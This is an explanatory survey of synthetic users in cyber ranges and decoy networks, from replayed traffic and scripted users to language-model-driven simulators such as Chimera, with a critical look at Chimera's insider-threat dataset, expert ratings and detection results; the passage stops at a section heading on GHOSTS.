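# Synthetic users driven by language models in cyber ranges and deception environments

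## Why fake networks need users, and how they were simulated before language models

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines that organisations use for training, testing or research on computer attacks and defence. It copies the desktops, servers, accounts and email of an ordinary company network. According to *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency NIST, it also connects them to a simulated internet with its own traffic and web pages. Because the copy has no employees, builders add synthetic users, which are programs that act as human users would by browsing, writing email and editing files. Decoy networks, which defenders set up to attract and watch real intruders, also lack people, and their builders can add synthetic users too. Since about 2023, some synthetic users have run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

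An emulated office might have 20 machines: sixteen desktops, a mail server, a file server, an internal website and a directory server that checks passwords. Software can build most of it. *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016) describes a tool from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that installs the operating systems and office programs and creates the accounts and mailboxes in bulk. But the finished office lacks background activity, the harmless traffic, logs, messages and files that ordinary users produce. The mailboxes are empty, the browsers have no history, and no stray traffic arrives because ranges normally have no link to the outside world. Ranges are still usually like this. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional ranges as static, with vulnerable machines that sit idle until the participant acts.

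The same 20 machines could serve as a trap. A honeypot is a decoy machine with no legitimate use, set up to attract and observe intruders. A honeynet is a network of honeypots. The broader term "deception environment" covers any set of decoy machines, accounts and files that a defender wants intruders to mistake for a real organisation's network.

### The two jobs of a synthetic user

In a range, synthetic users supply the activity that someone has to search to find an intruder. Suppose an attacker in the 20-machine office logs in to the file server at two in the afternoon. If it is the day's only login, finding it takes no skill and tests no product. Finding it is much harder among four hundred logins by sixteen people, some of whom mistype their passwords. Braje makes the same point about detectors, which are programs that label activity as harmless or malicious (or, in other uses, as human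 or automated). Detectors have more trouble when normal traffic surrounds an attack, because they commonly mistake normal traffic for malicious, and attackers often hide in it.

The lack of users also spoils training data. Dey, Costé and colleagues, who built a user simulator at Airbus CyberSecurity, point out in *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (2021) that the datasets for training detectors contain attacks but hardly any of the dubious things that legitimate employees do, such as scanning ports or plugging a USB stick into a sensitive machine. A detector trained on such data has few examples from which to learn the difference between a careless employee and an intruder.

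Oak Ridge National Laboratory faced a related problem when it tested AI-based detectors. The vulnerable machines it planted as targets had to behave like every other machine in the background traffic, or a detector could have singled them out without noticing any attack. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML) Security Tools* (2022) describes how synthetic users log in, go online and log out on the targets. The targets' addresses are scattered among those of the other machines, and the control signals run over separate network cards that the detectors don't monitor. Real people would do this better, but Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) note in *PHASE* that including them in large simulations is often infeasible or unethical.

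Users in a decoy network are there to help convince an intruder that the network is real. *Honeynet Project*, from the technical publisher InformIT, warned that most early honeypot products left recognisable signatures, so a moderately skilled attacker could spot the trap and move on to a safer target. InformIT also describes how the project began. The founder put a system online on 25 February 1999, and someone broke in within 15 minutes. The intruder soon realised something was wrong, erased the hard drive and never returned, so most of the data the experiment could have yielded was lost. The account is good evidence that an intruder's suspicion harms the defender, but it does not explain what gave the system away, so it is not evidence that missing users caused the suspicion.

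The case for simulating users in particular rests more on what malware already checks. Dey and colleagues cite work in which an empty recycle bin, or missing cookies and browsing history, identifies a machine that nobody has ever used. Some malware waits for someone to scroll through a Word document before acting, or measures how fast the mouse moves. They also judge, without testing it, that a desktop with no email or documents is a strong sign to a human adversary that nobody uses the machine.

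Adding users to a honeynet makes it harder to operate. O'Reilly's *How Honeynets Work* gives the classic rule that a honeynet has little or no production traffic, so anything that arrives is suspect, and anything that leaves implies that an intruder has taken over a machine. That rule no longer holds when sixteen synthetic employees browse and send mail all day. The operator has to log everything the software does and filter out that activity before looking for the intruder.

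### Replayed traffic

The simplest way to fill a network with traffic uses no simulated users. A tool records packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and replays them on the range, or it generates new streams that imitate a particular protocol. Braje rates this as easy to scale and good enough for many purposes, such as pushing as much data as possible through a link or a piece of software. But there are no users to click on a malicious link, and no infected desktop from which an attacker could move to the next machine. There is also no employee to notice if the mail server in the 20-machine office crashes at noon.

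Some researchers replay people's actions instead of their packets. The software operates real desktops, which an attacker can infect. *D2U* (Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) cites one such system, whose bots replay the recorded computer activity of West Point cadets. These bots can only repeat what was recorded, even though circumstances have since changed.

### Scripted users

A scripted user follows fixed or randomised instructions written in advance. Lincoln Laboratory's LARIAT, which dates from the early 2000s, carries out such instructions in real programs. Its virtual users control installed browsers, mail programs and office software through programming hooks. Where a program has no hook, a component called K0ALA finds the right button in the screen image and sends mouse and keyboard commands. Because the browser is real, browsing also produces the usual side effects, such as the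 lookup that turns a site's name into a numeric address. The drawback is the hardware required, since every user needs a complete operating system.

Range staff build simulated users' behaviour from small tasks. "Surf the web" and "compose a document" combine into "look up facts on a topic and put them in a report", and different mixtures of tasks simulate an analyst or an intelligence officer. The modelling language allows for some failures, so a user can switch to webmail if the mail server is down. Braje calls the resulting traffic "random (but semi-intelligent)" and lists responding to pop-up message windows as future work.

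Random pauses are the usual way to make a script look less mechanical. Dey and colleagues' simulator adds a random delay before each keystroke and moves the mouse in many small steps, at varying speed and with some inertia, which defeats malware that looks for straight lines and regular rhythms. They observe that an attacker then has to judge whether the scenario itself is credible. Random pauses don't help with this, because they disguise the script only over a few seconds, and over an afternoon the simulated user still opens and closes a spreadsheet for no reason.

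Scripts are still used. The 2018 version of GHOSTS, a framework from Carnegie Mellon University, read each user's actions and sample text from a configuration file. The Human plugin from the research organisation MITRE acts at randomised but predefined intervals. *ACTING* (2026) describes a platform that links several ranges. Staff set the number of users, their roles and a timestamped list of actions before an exercise starts, but a trainer can change the timeline while it runs.

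### Agents with goals

In *Testing Cyber Security with Simulated Humans*, Blythe, Botello and colleagues (2011) simulated users with software that was given goals and chose its own actions to meet them. They worked at the USC Information Sciences Institute on traffic for the US National Cyber Range. They used simulated users partly because human subjects are expensive, and each repeat of an experiment needs a new group because people learn from taking part.

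Their agents follow the belief-desire-intention model, a standard scheme in AI research. Each agent keeps a list of procedures it has begun. In every cycle, the program picks a procedure, either splits it into subtasks or performs one basic action on a real Windows desktop, and then updates the agent's information about its surroundings. When an action fails, the program searches its library for another procedure that reaches the same goal. A fatigue variable rises with time and work and makes errors more likely. When fatigue passes a threshold, the agent takes a break, perhaps to browse the web.

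The test scenario was a logistics team. A manager agent assigned cells of a shared spreadsheet to worker agents, who looked up each value on a website and entered it. When a phishing attack corrupted the sheet, the workers called an IT agent and stopped until it declared the problem fixed. In one experiment, Blythe and colleagues disabled half the websites at random. The agents met 6 in 10 goals by the deadline when each cell had one source site, and 9.5 in 10 when each had three. This is weak evidence of flexible planning, because with half the sites down, only about one cell in eight loses all three of its sources, and a script with a list of fallback sites should do about as well.

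In the other experiment, Blythe and colleagues varied how quickly the IT agent tired. It eventually cleared the backlog of requests when it rested every 40 time steps, but it never did when it rested every ten, and the whole team of seven made very slow progress. Traffic came in bursts, as the IT agent unblocked a group of waiting workers and then fell behind again. These bursts arose from the way the office divided its work, without being programmed, and a statistical traffic generator would have trouble producing them. Neither experiment included a comparison with a human office, so they don't show whether one would produce bursts of this shape.

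These agents could not read, so a worker reporting a finished task sent a real email across the network under test and sent its meaning separately, as a formal expression on an auxiliary network. The recipient could open the expression only once the email had arrived. This kept the timing and network load realistic, although the text of the email had no function. The method suits tests of network defences, but an intruder who opened a mailbox would not find the agents' actual messages in the emails.

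### Statistical models of a recorded person

Blythe and colleagues decided by hand what an office worker does, whereas Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge set out to learn it from a recording. For their system, D2U ("data driven user emulation"), they used a small program that noted every half second which application was at the front of the screen. They ran it on the work computers of two of the researchers, and the published analysis uses 42 days from one of them. The program recorded only application names and times, not what the person typed or read. After cleaning, each day is a sequence with one entry for every five seconds, and all rarely used applications share one label.

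A statistical model learns from these sequences to generate new days. The obvious choice is a Markov chain, which draws each entry at random according to how often it followed the current one in the recording. However, a Markov chain rarely keeps the simulated user in one application for long. If *p* is the probability that the application stays the same from one entry to the next, the probability of *k* such steps in a row is *p*^*k*, which shrinks quickly as *k* grows. With *p* = 0.95, for example, ten uninterrupted minutes in one program (120 steps) have a probability of about 0.2%, yet the real user sometimes stayed in one program for a long stretch. Oesch and colleagues got better results when the model drew a different application each time and then drew how long to stay in it from the recorded durations for that application.

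The chain also did not account for the time of day, so it put long log-outs in the middle of the working day. To correct this, the researchers cut the recording into one-hour windows, sorted the windows into seven clusters by their mix of applications, and trained a separate model on each cluster. To generate a day, the software picks a cluster for each hour, taking the previous two hours into account, and uses that cluster's model to generate the hour's activity.

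Behavioural fidelity is how closely a synthetic user's activity matches that of real people on a stated measure, and D2U had no such measure. Oesch and colleagues named four features that ought to match: the order of applications, the length of each stay, the time of day, and the total time in each application. They compared charts of generated and real days by eye because, they said, nobody knew what combination of measures captures a real user's behaviour. The version with durations and hourly clusters looked the most realistic. That judgement was the team's own and was based on the working habits of one of its members. More than 300 D2U users were already running in a test range.

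Inside each application, D2U relied on scripts. The browser script chose sites from a list of the hundred most popular in the United States. A D2U user might switch from the mail program to the word processor at a plausible moment and stay there for a plausible time, but it was not writing the document in response to any email. An operator could interrupt the user with a new command, but an incoming email could not.

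### What language models were expected to add

By 2021, synthetic users could operate a desktop, and the best of them followed believable schedules. But the text they produced was meaningless, their activities over a day had no common purpose except within narrow, hand-written tasks, and they reacted only to events that a programmer had foreseen. Oesch and colleagues described the logical next step as a user that could "read" chat messages and email and answer them realistically.

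A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, so it can write text on request. Early models did not write well enough to simulate users. Dey and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 35,000 emails so that it would write from keywords and a given tone, but only about a fifth of the results were usable after minor corrections. Later models write far better and can also run as agents: a program gives the model a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, carries out the action the model selects, reports the result and repeats. Blythe and colleagues' agents used a similar loop, but with a hand-written library instead of a general model. A model-driven user is a synthetic user whose decisions, text or both come from a large language model. Its builder supplies a persona, which is a written description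 of role, habits, contacts and temperament, and expects the model to produce sensible email, a reason for each task and a fitting response to whatever happens. It was less clear that this approach would improve timing, because D2U had learned its durations from a recording of a person at work, and a persona contains no such recording.

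## Simulated employees that plan and work through a day

A language model keeps no record of earlier calls, so the program calling it must resupply any earlier material the model needs. To simulate one employee for a month, the program has to store the persona, the events of previous days, the plan for today and the available tools, and insert each into the model's input at the right moment. If a colleague asks for help at eleven o'clock, the program must also prompt the model to rewrite the afternoon's plan.

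The pattern comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which filled a game world resembling *The Sims* with 25 characters. The program stores all of a character's experiences as sentences, has a language model draw broader conclusions from them, and retrieves memories when the character plans what to do next. The characters cook breakfast, go to work and talk to each other, but only inside the game, so they produce none of the logins, files or traffic that a cyber range needs.

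Chimera, a simulator from universities in Singapore and China, applies the pattern to a company whose employees use computers. The preprint *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) described it in August 2025, and a revised version by Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The researchers built it to produce data on insider threats, which means harm that comes from employees or from someone using an employee's account. Companies rarely share logs of such cases. Most of Chimera's output is the ordinary background activity that training ranges and decoy networks lack, though Chimera itself is neither.

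### Setting up the company

The operator starts with a type of organisation and a goal, such as a game studio that has to develop a third-person shooter. Chimera's algorithm takes five inputs: the employees, their roles, the computer systems, the goal and the length of the simulation. The operator can write these inputs by hand, or a language model can generate the company from its goal. In the conference slides by Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), the game studio has 20 people: a chief executive, eight developers, five designers and six testers.

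Next, every employee gets a persona. Yu and colleagues give a full example, Kenny T, a 38-year-old lead programmer who is organised, polite and calm under pressure, enjoys mentoring junior developers, and likes board games and science fiction. His persona also includes his email and network addresses, account name, password and permissions. His personality type is ISTJ, one of the sixteen in the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. Yu and colleagues expect the type to influence how often an employee writes, the tone of the messages, and the employee's willingness to take risks. They report no run without personality types, so the size of this influence is unknown.

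The persona contains one piece of information about timing, a line to the effect that Kenny likes to work until around 20:00.

The persona for Kenny, a game programmer, lists Visual Studio and Unreal Engine among his tools. But the algorithm gives every employee the same three tools: a terminal, a browser and a set of file operations. The installation instructions in the released code for *Chimera* set up a browser on Ubuntu Linux but not Visual Studio or Unreal Engine. Kenny's job therefore affects what he writes and looks up far more than which programs run on his machine.

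At least two model-driven agents play each employee. The "user" agent plans and assigns tasks, and the "assistant" agent carries them out with the tools. For example, the user agent might ask for a function's documentation. The assistant agent would then run the search and return the result, and the user agent would decide what to do next. Yu and colleagues took this division from CAMEL, an existing framework for conversations between agents, and did not compare it with using a single agent per employee.

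According to the preprint, each employee works in a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves much like its own machine. Any activity in a container can therefore be attributed to its employee. The released instructions, however, start a single container for the whole simulation. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge in the conference version that the system-level logs do not explicitly identify users, so an analyst has to match network packets to employees by timestamp.

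### Plans, memory and the clock

Chimera plans from the top down, with a language model writing the plan at each level:

- monthly plan = *f*(scenario)
- weekly plan = *f*(monthly plan, scenario)
- one employee's daily plan = *f*(employee, weekly plan, monthly plan, scenario)

All the agents attend a weekly meeting that divides the work by role, and each then turns its share into a daily schedule of times and task descriptions. So, unlike the scripted users described earlier, an employee who opens a file on Tuesday morning does so as part of work toward the company's goal.

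Each agent's memory has two parts. At the end of each day, the agent writes a report of what it finished, what remains and whom it talked to, which helps shape the next day's schedule. During the day, it also has its last five turns of interaction, which include messages, tool use and changes of plan. This is much less than the full record of experiences in *Generative Agents*. If Kenny promises on Tuesday to review a colleague's file on Friday, the promise soon drops out of the five-turn window, and he will probably forget it unless it is in Tuesday's report.

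Each employee also has a separate memory, so two people can remember the same meeting differently. Such contradictions are a known weakness of simulations in which language models write everything. *HBEE* (2026), which describes a later simulation of insiders, reports that the OrgForge-IT system addresses factual inconsistencies between the emails, tickets and other items that such a simulation produces.

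Yu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0 for meetings and daily scheduling. The model then gives nearly the same answer whenever it receives the same text. Kenny's Wednesday therefore differs from his Tuesday almost entirely because the report and the week's plan have changed.

Each real second represents 20 simulated seconds, so a nine-hour day takes 27 minutes to run. The day begins with the earliest task on anyone's schedule and ends when everyone has finished. The model's own delays should therefore become part of the employee's behaviour, a problem Yu and colleagues do not discuss. If the model needs ten seconds to compose an email, more than three minutes pass in the simulated office, and a busy server could make the whole company look slow. A later section covers other simulators, which set the timing of actions statistically.

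### One developer's day

Yu and colleagues print sample log entries from one developer at the game studio, dated Thursday 15 May 2025. Together, the entries and the algorithm show how a day unfolds.

Before work starts, the program gives the planning agent the developer's persona, the week's plan and Wednesday's report, and the agent returns a schedule. The program then steps through the day in time slots, and in each slot all the employees carry out their current tasks in parallel.

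The sample entries begin with a login at 15:00:06. At 15:57:13 the developer saves a file called test.py, a short script that uses Pygame, a Python library for simple games. Two and a half minutes later he searches Google for "coding". At 16:21:20 he emails the script to a second developer, copies a designer, and asks for help revising it.

After a time slot that includes communication, a language model receives the current plans and the state of the company and rewrites the rest of the schedule. The text of an email can therefore lead the second developer to make room for the revision before going home. D2U's users could not replan this way, and Blythe and colleagues' agents could do so only in response to messages in a formal code.

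The order of events makes sense, since a person writes a script, looks something up and asks for a review. The details are less convincing. A professional developer has little reason to search for the word "coding", and nobody builds a commercial third-person shooter in Pygame. A program following a fixed list of steps could have produced the same hour. The advantage of the language model is that nobody had to write the list, and another employee would get a different one.

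Chimera records every action in up to six kinds of log. Four cover logins, emails, web browsing and file operations, and the other two record network packets and system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system. For example, the web record for the Google search contains the address and the returned page. The samples also include a 74-byte packet and a system-level event from the same second. The running process in that event is Python, where an analyst would expect a browser.

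The operator controls idleness through a setting separate from the personas. In the released code, this setting is called "loaf_rate" and is the fraction of employees who browse aimlessly in each interval. The example value is 0.3.

### Placing an insider in the routine

Chimera gives some employees an attack to carry out alongside their normal work. The dataset covers 15 attacks, which Yu and colleagues based on an existing classification and public records, including those of the FBI and US prosecutors. Six involve employees who betray the company, four involve outsiders using stolen credentials, and two involve people who leak something by accident. The remaining three combine several methods and follow well-known real cases.

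A structured file specifies who carries out each attack, what they want, when, where, why and how. The "how" is a list of steps labelled with codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. In one theft of intellectual property, the insider recruits colleagues to get access, then emails the administrators to ask for higher privileges, and finally copies source code and design documents to a removable drive. The model fills in the details, so the insiders at the hospital and the game studio can write different emails for the same step.

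Chimera searches the chosen employee's schedule for a good time to attack and inserts the attack there. The insider does ordinary work for the rest of the day. Because Chimera inserts the attack itself, it can label the attack's actions in the logs automatically, which spares the researchers the most laborious part of building such a dataset. In the released code, a separate program selects the date and runs that day with the attack included. *HBEE* also uses an insider that follows human instructions, and studies whether defenders can detect it.

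Yu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for tasks that need creativity or strategy, such as an insider's attacks, and to 0 for scheduling and meetings. Some of the difference between malicious and harmless activity may therefore come from the temperature, and a detector could learn to recognise its effects instead of the attack.

### The dataset

Yu and colleagues used Chimera to simulate three organisations of 20 employees each for one month. A game studio worked on a shooter, a financial firm designed an arbitrage fund, and a medical institution collected health records and analysed influenza trends. The dataset, ChimeraLog, has about 25 billion entries and represents more than 160 hours of activity, or about 20 working days of eight hours. System logs make up 18.2 billion entries, network packets 4.5 billion, and application events 2.0 billion. About 5 billion entries, or one in five,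 come from attacks, a far higher share than any real company would see.

The application figures are hard to believe. They include 0.2 billion logins in a single month, or more than three million for each of the 60 employees. Even if each of the three language models in the study produced a full set of logs, each employee would still average over a million logins per set. The same paper gives an average of 6,627 events for the game studio with GPT-4o. If that is a daily figure, the monthly total would be over a hundred thousand events, a tiny fraction of two billion. Outsiders could not check these figures by counting events, because in July 2026 the project's web page, *Dataset and Source Code*, still listed the dataset as being in transfer from a server.

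### Same office, different model

Yu and colleagues simulated the game studio with three models, using identical prompts, to find out how much the choice of model matters. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024), DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (generally available from February 2025), all old by the standards of late 2026. The last row of the table shows the number of failed tasks divided by the number of events.

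| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average start of day | 07:41 | 06:58 | 07:43 |
| Average end of day | 19:48 | 19:01 | 22:47 |
| Events | 6,627 | 4,522 | 4,735 |
| Internal communications | 2,829 | 349 | 390 |
| Failed tasks | 985 | 1,017 | 872 |
| Failures per 100 events | 14.9 | 22.5 | 18.4 |

The simulated employees run by DeepSeek worked until 22:47 on average, and sometimes until midnight, although neither the persona nor the schedule called for this. Yu and colleagues attribute the late hours to loops in which the agents kept refining a document and never agreed that it was finished, even though the prompts set limits. This fault in how one model ends a task would make the office look, to an intruder or a detector, like one where people stay late every night.

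Communication varied even more, with GPT-4o's employees communicating about eight times as often as Gemini's. If the event totals include these messages, they make up 43% of GPT-4o's events and about 8% of the other two models' events. Without them, GPT-4o's office would have been the least active of the three. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is the best model for simulating employees, partly because its logs are the most varied and communicative. But they had no count from a real 20-person studio for comparison, so GPT-4o's employees may write far too much, or the others far too little.

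Gemini failed most often on small tasks such as looking up a reference or emailing a colleague, with 22.5% unresolved at the first try, though nearly all succeeded in the end. About 85% of the failures came from incorrect use of tools, including badly formatted parameters and calls to functions that did not exist. Newer models handle tools much better, so this part of the result is probably the most out of date. They may not keep more normal hours, however, because nothing in Chimera's design ties the hours to a recording of real people.

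Working hours can also change how visible an attack is. In one of the attack files in the released code, the insider acts "after hours". Activity at 21:00 stands out much more in an office that empties by 19:01 than in one where the whole team is still editing documents.

### CERT and TWOS, the datasets used for comparison

Yu and colleagues compared ChimeraLog mainly with CERT, the most widely used synthetic dataset on insider threats, and with TWOS, which recorded real people.

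Carnegie Mellon University and the company ExactData made the CERT dataset in 2013 for a US defence research programme. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how a generator writes the logs directly, without simulated users operating computers. The logs cover 500 days at a large organisation. To produce them, the generator models employees' network of relationships, their interests, their fixed personality traits and their changing job satisfaction. These variables affect one another. For instance, when a layoff hits a department, the remaining staff's job satisfaction falls and they become less punctual. In one attack scenario, one of these employees uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

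For early versions of CERT, the generator picked a mix of topics for each email or web page and drew characteristic words at random from Wikipedia articles on those topics. Later it drew whole sentences instead. The text was never meant to make sense, and Glasser and Lindauer note that it suits only tests of software that identifies topics. They add that synthetic data in general is realistic only in the respects that its makers designed in and tested. Researchers can use CERT to test whether a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most, but not whether those employees are more likely to be malicious, because that depends on what the makers assumed.

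Yu and colleagues used version 6.2 of CERT, in which only five of 4,000 users are insiders. Detection is easier in version 4.2, which has 70 insiders among 1,000 users. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviews 131 studies and finds that nearly half used version 4.2 and less than a quarter used 6.2. It concludes that many published detection scores are inflated.

The TWOS dataset comes from a five-day competition in which 24 university students formed six teams and played rival companies. The game rewarded both normal and malicious behaviour, and software recorded the students' mouse and keyboard use, files and messages. The behaviour is therefore human, but it comes from students in a contest, who were active around the clock. Codes replace much of the text to protect their privacy.

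### The expert ratings

Yu and colleagues asked five experts, each with at least five years of experience in security and AI, to rate shuffled log entries, 100 from each dataset, on a scale from 1 (very unrealistic) to 5 (very realistic). ChimeraLog averaged 4.20, TWOS 4.25 and CERT 1.78.

CERT's low score is credible, and the experts' main complaint was that its content was random and nearly meaningless. Glasser and Lindauer had already warned of this, so ChimeraLog beat CERT on something CERT's makers had not tried to get right. Chimera's sample email is a coherent project update. A later section discusses it along with other generated text.

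The near tie with TWOS is much weaker evidence, because the experts judged individual entries, while plans and memory are meant to keep a whole day consistent. A login record contains little more than a name, a time and a container number, so almost any such record looks realistic. One question was whether the timestamps and frequency of events fit a normal working day, which a single entry can hardly show. Experts rating single entries would not notice that DeepSeek's simulated employees worked until 22:47 every night, or that a developer forgot a promise.

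Half of the entries came from attacks, and Yu and colleagues do not report results for the two halves separately, although using Chimera as background activity depends on the harmless half. They also left out network packets and system calls because people cannot easily read them. These make up more than 90% of ChimeraLog, and they are the logs that might show a Python process where a browser should be.

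TWOS is also an odd benchmark for office activity. Its sample email has random codes in place of names and times, and includes a password for a competition slot. The experts who rated such material 4.25 may have recognised that people wrote it, rather than that it resembled a normal workplace. Shuffling the entries did little to hide their origin, since readers could identify TWOS by the codes and CERT by the disconnected sentences.

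The experts agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha compares the disagreement about each item with the spread of all the ratings, so CERT's very low scores raise it by widening the spread. The experts may have agreed that CERT is bad while disagreeing about whether ChimeraLog or TWOS is better.

### Variety is a poor stand-in for realism

Yu and colleagues also counted ChimeraLog's events by hour and found a morning peak, a dip at lunch and a decline in the evening. CERT's logs follow a normal-looking working day too, because its makers designed them to.

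Their other measures concern variety. Behavioural entropy is high when a user spreads activity evenly over many kinds of action, and low when one kind dominates. Four equally common actions give 2 bits. In the slides, Yu and colleagues report 2.12 for ChimeraLog, 0.92 for CERT and 0.72 for a dataset that appears to be LANL, which comes from a real network. They treat the higher value as closer to real companies, but the real network had the lowest score, and a user who chose every action at random would score highest. LANL covers fewer kinds of activity, which may explain its low score, but in that case the comparison has little to do with realism.

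The remaining measure uses file compression. A program such as gzip shrinks repetitive data more than varied data, and Yu and colleagues define the complexity of a user's log as

*C* = 1 − (compressed size ÷ original size).

ChimeraLog scores 77.9%, CERT 41.2% and TWOS 21.6%, and the paper interprets the high score as a sign of less repetition. Under its formula, however, a higher score means more repetition, since ChimeraLog would have shrunk to 22.1% of its size and TWOS only to 78.4%. Either the formula has a misprint, or ChimeraLog is the most repetitive of the three.

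### Detection results

Yu and colleagues trained four existing detectors on each dataset and tested them on a held-out part of it. The detectors were a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional neural network (CNN), a graph network that also uses connections between users (GCN), and DS-IID, which combines two neural networks. The detectors used daily summaries of each user's activity, so the wording of Chimera's emails probably mattered little.

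The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm) and are high only if both are high. The last column shows scores for detectors trained on CERT and tested on Chimera's three organisations.

| Detector | Game studio | Finance | Medical | CERT | Trained on CERT, tested on Chimera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
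| SVM | 0.744 | 0.691 | 0.717 | 0.907 | 0.462 |
| CNN | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.817 | 0.924 | 0.462 |
| GCN | 0.699 | 0.707 | 0.702 | 0.935 | 0.462 |
| DS-IID | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.955 | 0.464–0.471 |

All four detectors did worse on Chimera's logs than on CERT. Their scores in the table average 0.76 on ChimeraLog and 0.93 on CERT. The abstract of the 2025 preprint reports averages of 0.83 and 0.99, which must be wrong because each is higher than all the scores it is meant to average. The abstract of the 2026 version omits these figures, but the project's web page still had them in July 2026.

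Another table in the same paper gives DS-IID a score of 0.824 on CERT instead of 0.955. If the lower figure is correct, the detector with the best score on CERT did at least as well on Chimera's game studio as on CERT.

The test data also look unlike any real company. If *a* is the share of attacks in a test set, *A* the detector's accuracy (the share of all its labels that are correct), *P* its precision and *R* its recall, then the missed attacks and false alarms add up to

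1 − *A* = *a* × [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*].

The SVM's published accuracy of 0.873, precision of 0.884 and recall of 0.931 on CERT imply that about 66% of the test items were attacks, while the figures for DS-IID imply 32%. Only five of the 4,000 users in CERT version 6.2 are insiders, and Yu and colleagues state that they kept the original proportions. So they either rebalanced the data, perhaps differently for different detectors, or made errors in the table. Either way, the scores don't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in a company where insiders are rare. Jurišić and Tomičić found the same problem with version 4.2.

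In the last column, three of the four detectors trained on CERT labelled everything in Chimera's logs as an attack. Their recall was 1.000 and their precision 0.300 for all three organisations, so 30% of these test items were attacks. The fourth detector, DS-IID, found 70% to 75% of the attacks, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false.

Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that detectors trained on older synthetic data fail in realistic settings. The result shows that the two datasets differ so much that a detector trained on one flags harmless activity in the other as malicious. That would also happen if Chimera's employees were the unrealistic ones, for example if they produced far more events per day.

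Yu and colleagues also conclude that training on ChimeraLog prepares a detector better for unfamiliar data. The results for DS-IID support this, as it scored 0.74 to 0.80 on CERT after training on Chimera, but the other three detectors scored between 0.32 and 0.64. Some did badly even when they were trained on one Chimera organisation and tested on another. The SVM trained on the medical institution scored 0.25 on the game studio, well below the 0.462 that the CERT-trained detectors got by flagging everything. Yu and colleagues did not test any of the detectors on a real company's logs, which is the comparison that could show whether training on simulated employees helps.

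## Turning a model's decisions into activity on real machines

A language model outputs text, so it cannot by itself use the terminal, browser and file operations that Chimera's employees had. If a model outputs "read the news, then answer Anna" for an accountant, ordinary software has to turn that sentence into the clicks, running programs and network packets that a detector or an intruder can observe.

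The program that calls the model needs each decision in a fixed form, such as the action "open page" and an address, which it passes to software that controls a browser. The operating system can log the start of the browser process. The browser then looks up the site's IP address, opens a connection, downloads the page with its images and scripts, and stores cookies and a history entry on the disk. A decision to answer an email from Anna takes more steps. The program has to find her message, give its text to the model, put the reply into the mail program and press "send". The mail server then makes its own log entries.

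A program can skip most of this by requesting the page directly. It receives the page's text, but no browser runs, the history stays empty, and the images and scripts never load. GHOSTS, Carnegie Mellon's framework for simulated users, avoids such shortcuts because its developers expected participants in an exercise to notice them (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, *GHOSTS in the Machine*, 2018). It controls the browser installed on the machine instead, even though some programs are hard to control this way. During development, the team kept asking whether an action would look reasonable to someone watching over the user's shoulder.

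Builders can vary how much the model decides. It can write a complete script, or playbook, which ordinary software then runs. It can choose activities from a fixed menu, each carried out by ready-made code. Or it can watch the screen and choose every click. A model that decides more often can respond to more unexpected events, but it costs more and makes the synthetic user slower.

### Writing a playbook in advance

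*Simulating Web User Behavior Using LLM-Driven Browser Automation* (2025), a master's thesis from the Austrian Institute of Technology, simulates the operator of a central alarm system who uses ZoneMinder, a program for surveillance cameras, in a browser. A researcher describes the operator's behaviour in ordinary language, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turns the description into a playbook in YAML, a text format for structured data. For the start of a shift, the playbook might include steps for opening the login page, typing the password, selecting a camera, waiting 40 seconds and opening the list of recent alarms. Playwright, a library that lets programs control browsers, then carries out the steps.

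The thesis adds this browser component to AttackMate, which the institute built to simulate attackers. Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) explain in *AttackMate* that most such tools install software on the target machines and leave suspicious traces there. AttackMate can write every command to a log file, according to the Austrian Institute of Technology's *Basic Usage*. People building training data can use this log to identify which activity came from the simulated operator.

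Cybersecurity experts then compared the simulated behaviour with human behaviour in an evaluation modelled on the Turing test, where judges try to tell a machine from a person. The institute's online record of the thesis has only an abstract, which concludes that language models can produce convincingly human-like interactions. The abstract does not give the number of judges or their scores, so it does not show whether they did better than guessing.

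The alarm operator is also an easy case because the job repeats a few actions in one web application, whereas an accountant switches between mail, spreadsheets and websites all day. A single session may not reveal a playbook's main weakness, which is repetition. If the software runs Monday's playbook again on Tuesday, the operator selects the same cameras with the same pauses.

Ordinary software can supply some variety. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes Droids, a framework for scripted users that also reads YAML files. It builds a user's day from primitive jobs that perform single actions, stochastic jobs that add randomness, and composite jobs that control the order and run several jobs at once. A profile sets how active the user is, how much traffic goes to websites and file servers, and how irregular the timing is. A language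 model could write such a profile once, and the software would generate a different day from it on every run. Droids' simulated attackers use the same random building blocks as its harmless users, which makes it harder for a detector to recognise attacks by how the software generates timing.

Like earlier scripted users, the alarm operator reacts only to events that someone foresaw. Without a branch for alarms, the playbook continues when one goes off. It can also stop if a new cookie notice covers a button. But staff can read and correct a playbook beforehand, and the range needs no access to a model during the exercise. Staff can also repeat exactly the same activity to compare two detectors, which is difficult with a model that makes new decisions each time.

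### Choosing from a menu: GHOSTS

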